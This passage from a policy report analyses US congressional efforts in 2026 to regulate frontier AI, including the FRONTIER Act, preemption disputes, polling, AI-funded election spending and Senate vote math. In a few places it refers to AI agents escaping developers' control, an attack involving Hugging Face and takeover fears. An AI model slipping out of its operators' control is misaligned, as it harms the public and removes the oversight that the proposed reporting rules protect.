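Computing thresholds may also become outdated. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialized models could prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it covered. A year later he signed SB 53, which also uses a computing threshold but requires a state department to recommend updates. An imperfect threshold is tolerable if someone can correct it, but the FRONTIER Act would only partly allow such corrections.

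Trump mainly argues that slowing down would give China an advantage. Representative Obernolte replies that a federal framework would help keep the United States in the lead, according to Roll Call. The China argument is a strong objection to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, which would pause advanced AI development. It gives little reason to oppose a duty to protect model weights and report their theft, because Chinese intelligence services are among the more likely thieves.

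Another worry is that the largest companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to win regulation that would hurt start-ups. In September, Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Taken literally, his question undercuts Sacks's accusation, because a company has no selfish reason to seek rules that would bankrupt it. The FRONTIER Act would also spare small developers most of its duties.

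Some people who share the worry about capture want legislation even more. Bolden reports in *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies* that, after the election, more than 50 advocacy groups asked Democratic leaders not to let allies of the big technology companies chair important committees. The groups want chairs who will write binding rules and refuse money from the industry's political groups.

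Dean Ball argues that courts can already apply ordinary liability law. His argument is more persuasive for common accidents than for a disaster that would bankrupt the developer. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, also sees a gap in liability for what happens inside a laboratory, and he wants legislation to clarify companies' responsibility for models they never intended to release.

### The case for acting now

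Van Hollen argues that the Senate "moves like a glacier" while the risks of AI approach quickly (quoted in Popli, 2026, *Van Hollen Puts AI at Center of His Challenge to Schumer*). John Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, wrote to both men on 19 November that experts expect the near-term risk of a catastrophic incident to grow as models improve. Even if the FRONTIER Act became law, its verifiers might not report for about two years.

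Defenders of Johnson's caution can also use this argument, because a statute written for today's systems may be out of date before it takes full effect. Van Hollen proposes enforceable rules now and a longer-term framework later, according to *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader* (Giella, 2026). His plan would work only if Congress returned to the subject.

Supporters of legislation also point to the incidents of 2026. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced a bill on AI agents in September. *Action, not vacation* (Stan, 2026) reported that 107 House Democrats had asked Johnson to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. A sceptic could reply that the attack injured nobody and is poor evidence of a coming catastrophe. Trump calls the claim that AI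 will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Congress could reject that claim and still require companies to report when they lose control of their agents.

Trahan's other reason for acting early is that the government needs time to build expertise. An office that starts hiring after an emergency begins will be little help during it. The June draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years for CAISI, the federal office that tests AI models, and let it pay technical experts more.

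One objection to federal regulation is that the government may do it badly. Anita Chabria notes in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* that it is struggling even to contain measles. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, in a survey from 17–23 February, Democrats had less confidence than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. This may partly explain why many Democrats who favour federal rules are reluctant to give up state ones.

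On balance, the arguments for waiting are stronger against detailed technical standards than against legislating at all. Incident reports and a well-staffed testing office don't require settled science, and both would help resolve the open scientific questions.

### Where the parties and companies stand

Trump has asked Congress for a light national standard that would override state laws, and has repeatedly said that little regulation is needed. Other Republicans have moved further towards safety rules. John Thune, the Senate majority leader until January, has been revising a 2023 AI bill with Ted Cruz and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. WLRN, citing Politico, reports that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating their models' harms. Cruz told the Associated Press that he hoped the parties could find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next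 Congress (WFTV, *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*).

Democrats have not agreed on a bill, although their leaders have called for action. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, said in September that Congress must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). Schumer's spokeswoman promises "comprehensive legislation" on the risks to national security, workers and consumers. But the House Democrats' own AI commission, whose co-chairs include Gottheimer and Ted Lieu, said the June draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". This was a serious problem for Trahan, a Democrat, because the objection came from her own party.

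Developers disagree about how strict the rules should be. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all endorsed a slower pace in September, but people at OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for rival campaigns on the issue.

Trade groups mostly want a single national standard. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft. NetChoice, whose members include large internet companies, supported the general effort but thought the audits were too aggressive and worried about trade secrets. Keith reports that Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told a panel on 1 December that "preemption for its own sake is not really an objective". His association was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill, according to Broadband Breakfast.

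Safety groups want federal duties but object to preempting state laws in exchange. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the June draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control, but said it did not do enough to justify overriding the states. State lawmakers such as Utah's Doug Fiefia accept a federal role in catastrophic risk but oppose broad preemption.

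Sponsors must therefore choose between overriding state laws and letting stronger ones stand. Overriding them makes a bill more attractive to Trump and the industry but less so to Democrats and safety groups. Trahan told Hendrix that she would accept preemption only in return for "the strongest possible federal standard", and she and Obernolte may no longer agree on what that requires. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may advance her revised bill without him.

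### What the polls show

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026. It asked whether, in regulating AI, "the government has done (too little), (too much), or about the right amount". The results, from Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), were:

| | Sample | Too little | About right | Too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
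| All adults | 1,330 | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Democrats | 646 | 77% | 14% | 9% |
| Independents | 115 | 72% | 18% | 10% |
| Republicans | 519 | 53% | 39% | 7% |

Even among Republicans, a small majority wanted more regulation. But the question wasn't about a particular government or risk, so someone worried about fake videos and someone worried about pathogens would both answer "too little".

Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters on 15–18 May how urgent it was for the federal government to address AI regulation. Forty per cent answered "extremely" and 37% "very". Asked what regulation should prioritize, 80% chose protecting the public interest and 19% promoting innovation. The second question probably exaggerates the consensus, because few people want to oppose the public interest.

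In an Associated Press-NORC poll later in the year, 64% of respondents said AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

In an exit poll at the November election, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring. The figure is hard to interpret because it combines AI with data centres, and a voter angry about electricity bills may have no view on model testing. None of these questions was about preemption, the issue that most divides the bills' supporters.

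### What AI money bought

Two political networks with AI backers spent well over $100 million on the 2026 elections. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, received money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investor Marc Andreessen, and spent at least $54 million. Public First, which wants stricter rules, spent more than $63 million by its own count. Carson co-founded it, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. These details come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), an analysis of federal election records. Anthropic itself gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

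The networks' biggest fight was over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in a Democratic primary for the House. Sledge counts $21.3 million in spending on the race. NDTV Profit puts the total closer to $23 million, with $15 million for Bores and $8 million against him. He lost in June. A state legislator considering a safety bill could take his loss as a warning, although Bores's supporters outspent his opponents by almost two to one.

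The win rates are not very informative, because Leading the Future gave to many candidates in safe seats. Forty-one of the 48 congressional candidates it backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. Leading the Future's top recipients also don't all share its views. One of them, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, supports "federal guardrails". Public First helped elect Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

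After the Bores race and protests from OpenAI employees, Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, thinks members of Congress now fear voters on this issue more than they fear the money. Even so, opponents of regulation can block a bill by winning at any one stage of the legislative process.

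### Committees, 60 votes and a veto

A bill usually goes first to the committees responsible for its subject, whose chairs largely decide whether to take it up. AI falls under many committees. The FRONTIER Act went to two in the House, and a bill that also dealt with criminal liability or intelligence agencies could have to go to others. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own framework in October, and Mark Warner, who may chair the Intelligence Committee, published his in July. Zoe Lofgren, who is in line to lead the House science committee, has made AI a priority but expects partisan politics to complicate legislation on it, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump's science cuts 'more difficult'*.

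The House can pass a bill by a simple majority. In the Senate, opponents can filibuster most bills, prolonging debate indefinitely unless 60 senators vote to end it. The budget procedure that avoids this threshold isn't meant for safety rules. Overriding a presidential veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber.

Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. If every member votes and Democrats stay united, they will need this many Republicans:

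| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | At least 259 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | At least 259 | Up to 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

A bill could plausibly win the four Republican senators it would need to reach 60 votes. In November 73 senators voted to advance a bill on federal permits, so bills can pass that threshold when both parties want them. Overriding a veto would be much harder, because 11 senators and about 31 representatives would have to defy a Republican president. Trump might sign a bill that gave him the national standard he asked for, but he would probably insist that it preempt state laws.

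Senators could lower these barriers somewhat. Van Hollen argued for changes to the filibuster when he challenged Schumer for the party's leadership, according to The Ritz Herald's *Schumer Retains Senate Leadership as Nvidia CEO Denies Sharing Sensitive Information*. He also endorsed a proposal from Jeff Merkley, an Oregon Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, to speed up votes on certain bipartisan bills once a committee has approved them. These bills would need two-thirds of the vote to pass, so the proposal would save time without reducing the number of votes needed. Any bill that passed this way would have enough Senate support to override a veto.

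In July Obernolte was "cautiously optimistic" that a bill would be signed by the end of the year, but little time remains. Congress must also extend government funding by 11 December, and unfinished bills expire on 3 January.

### Would a special committee help?

Hickenlooper's letter proposed a Senate select committee on AI with the power and resources to keep up with the technology. Van Hollen, whom Schumer defeated on 1 December, preferred a joint committee of both chambers. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* (Center for American Progress, 2026) also supports a joint committee, because of the danger from AI systems that automate AI research.

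As of 4 December neither committee existed, and no leader able to create one had promised to. Schumer has not given his view. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a select panel in the House, but some incoming chairs have since lobbied against it to protect their own committees' authority, according to a Semafor report cited by Lau and colleagues. In the Senate, Ron Wyden, the incoming Finance chairman, wants to see the details first. Cruz said taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense".

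The House has an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. Its co-chairs are the Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. They plan to help write bills and, after an AI failure, use their contacts in industry and government to work out what happened. But a caucus is an informal group, so it can't subpoena a company or send a bill to the floor.

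A special committee on AI might not be able to send bills to the floor. Congress often creates such committees only to investigate, and a committee of that kind would add expertise without reducing the number of chairs who have to agree. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, created in 1946, was an exception, with authority over nearly all nuclear legislation. That authority made it unusually effective, but critics came to see it as too close to the nuclear industry, and Congress abolished it in 1977.
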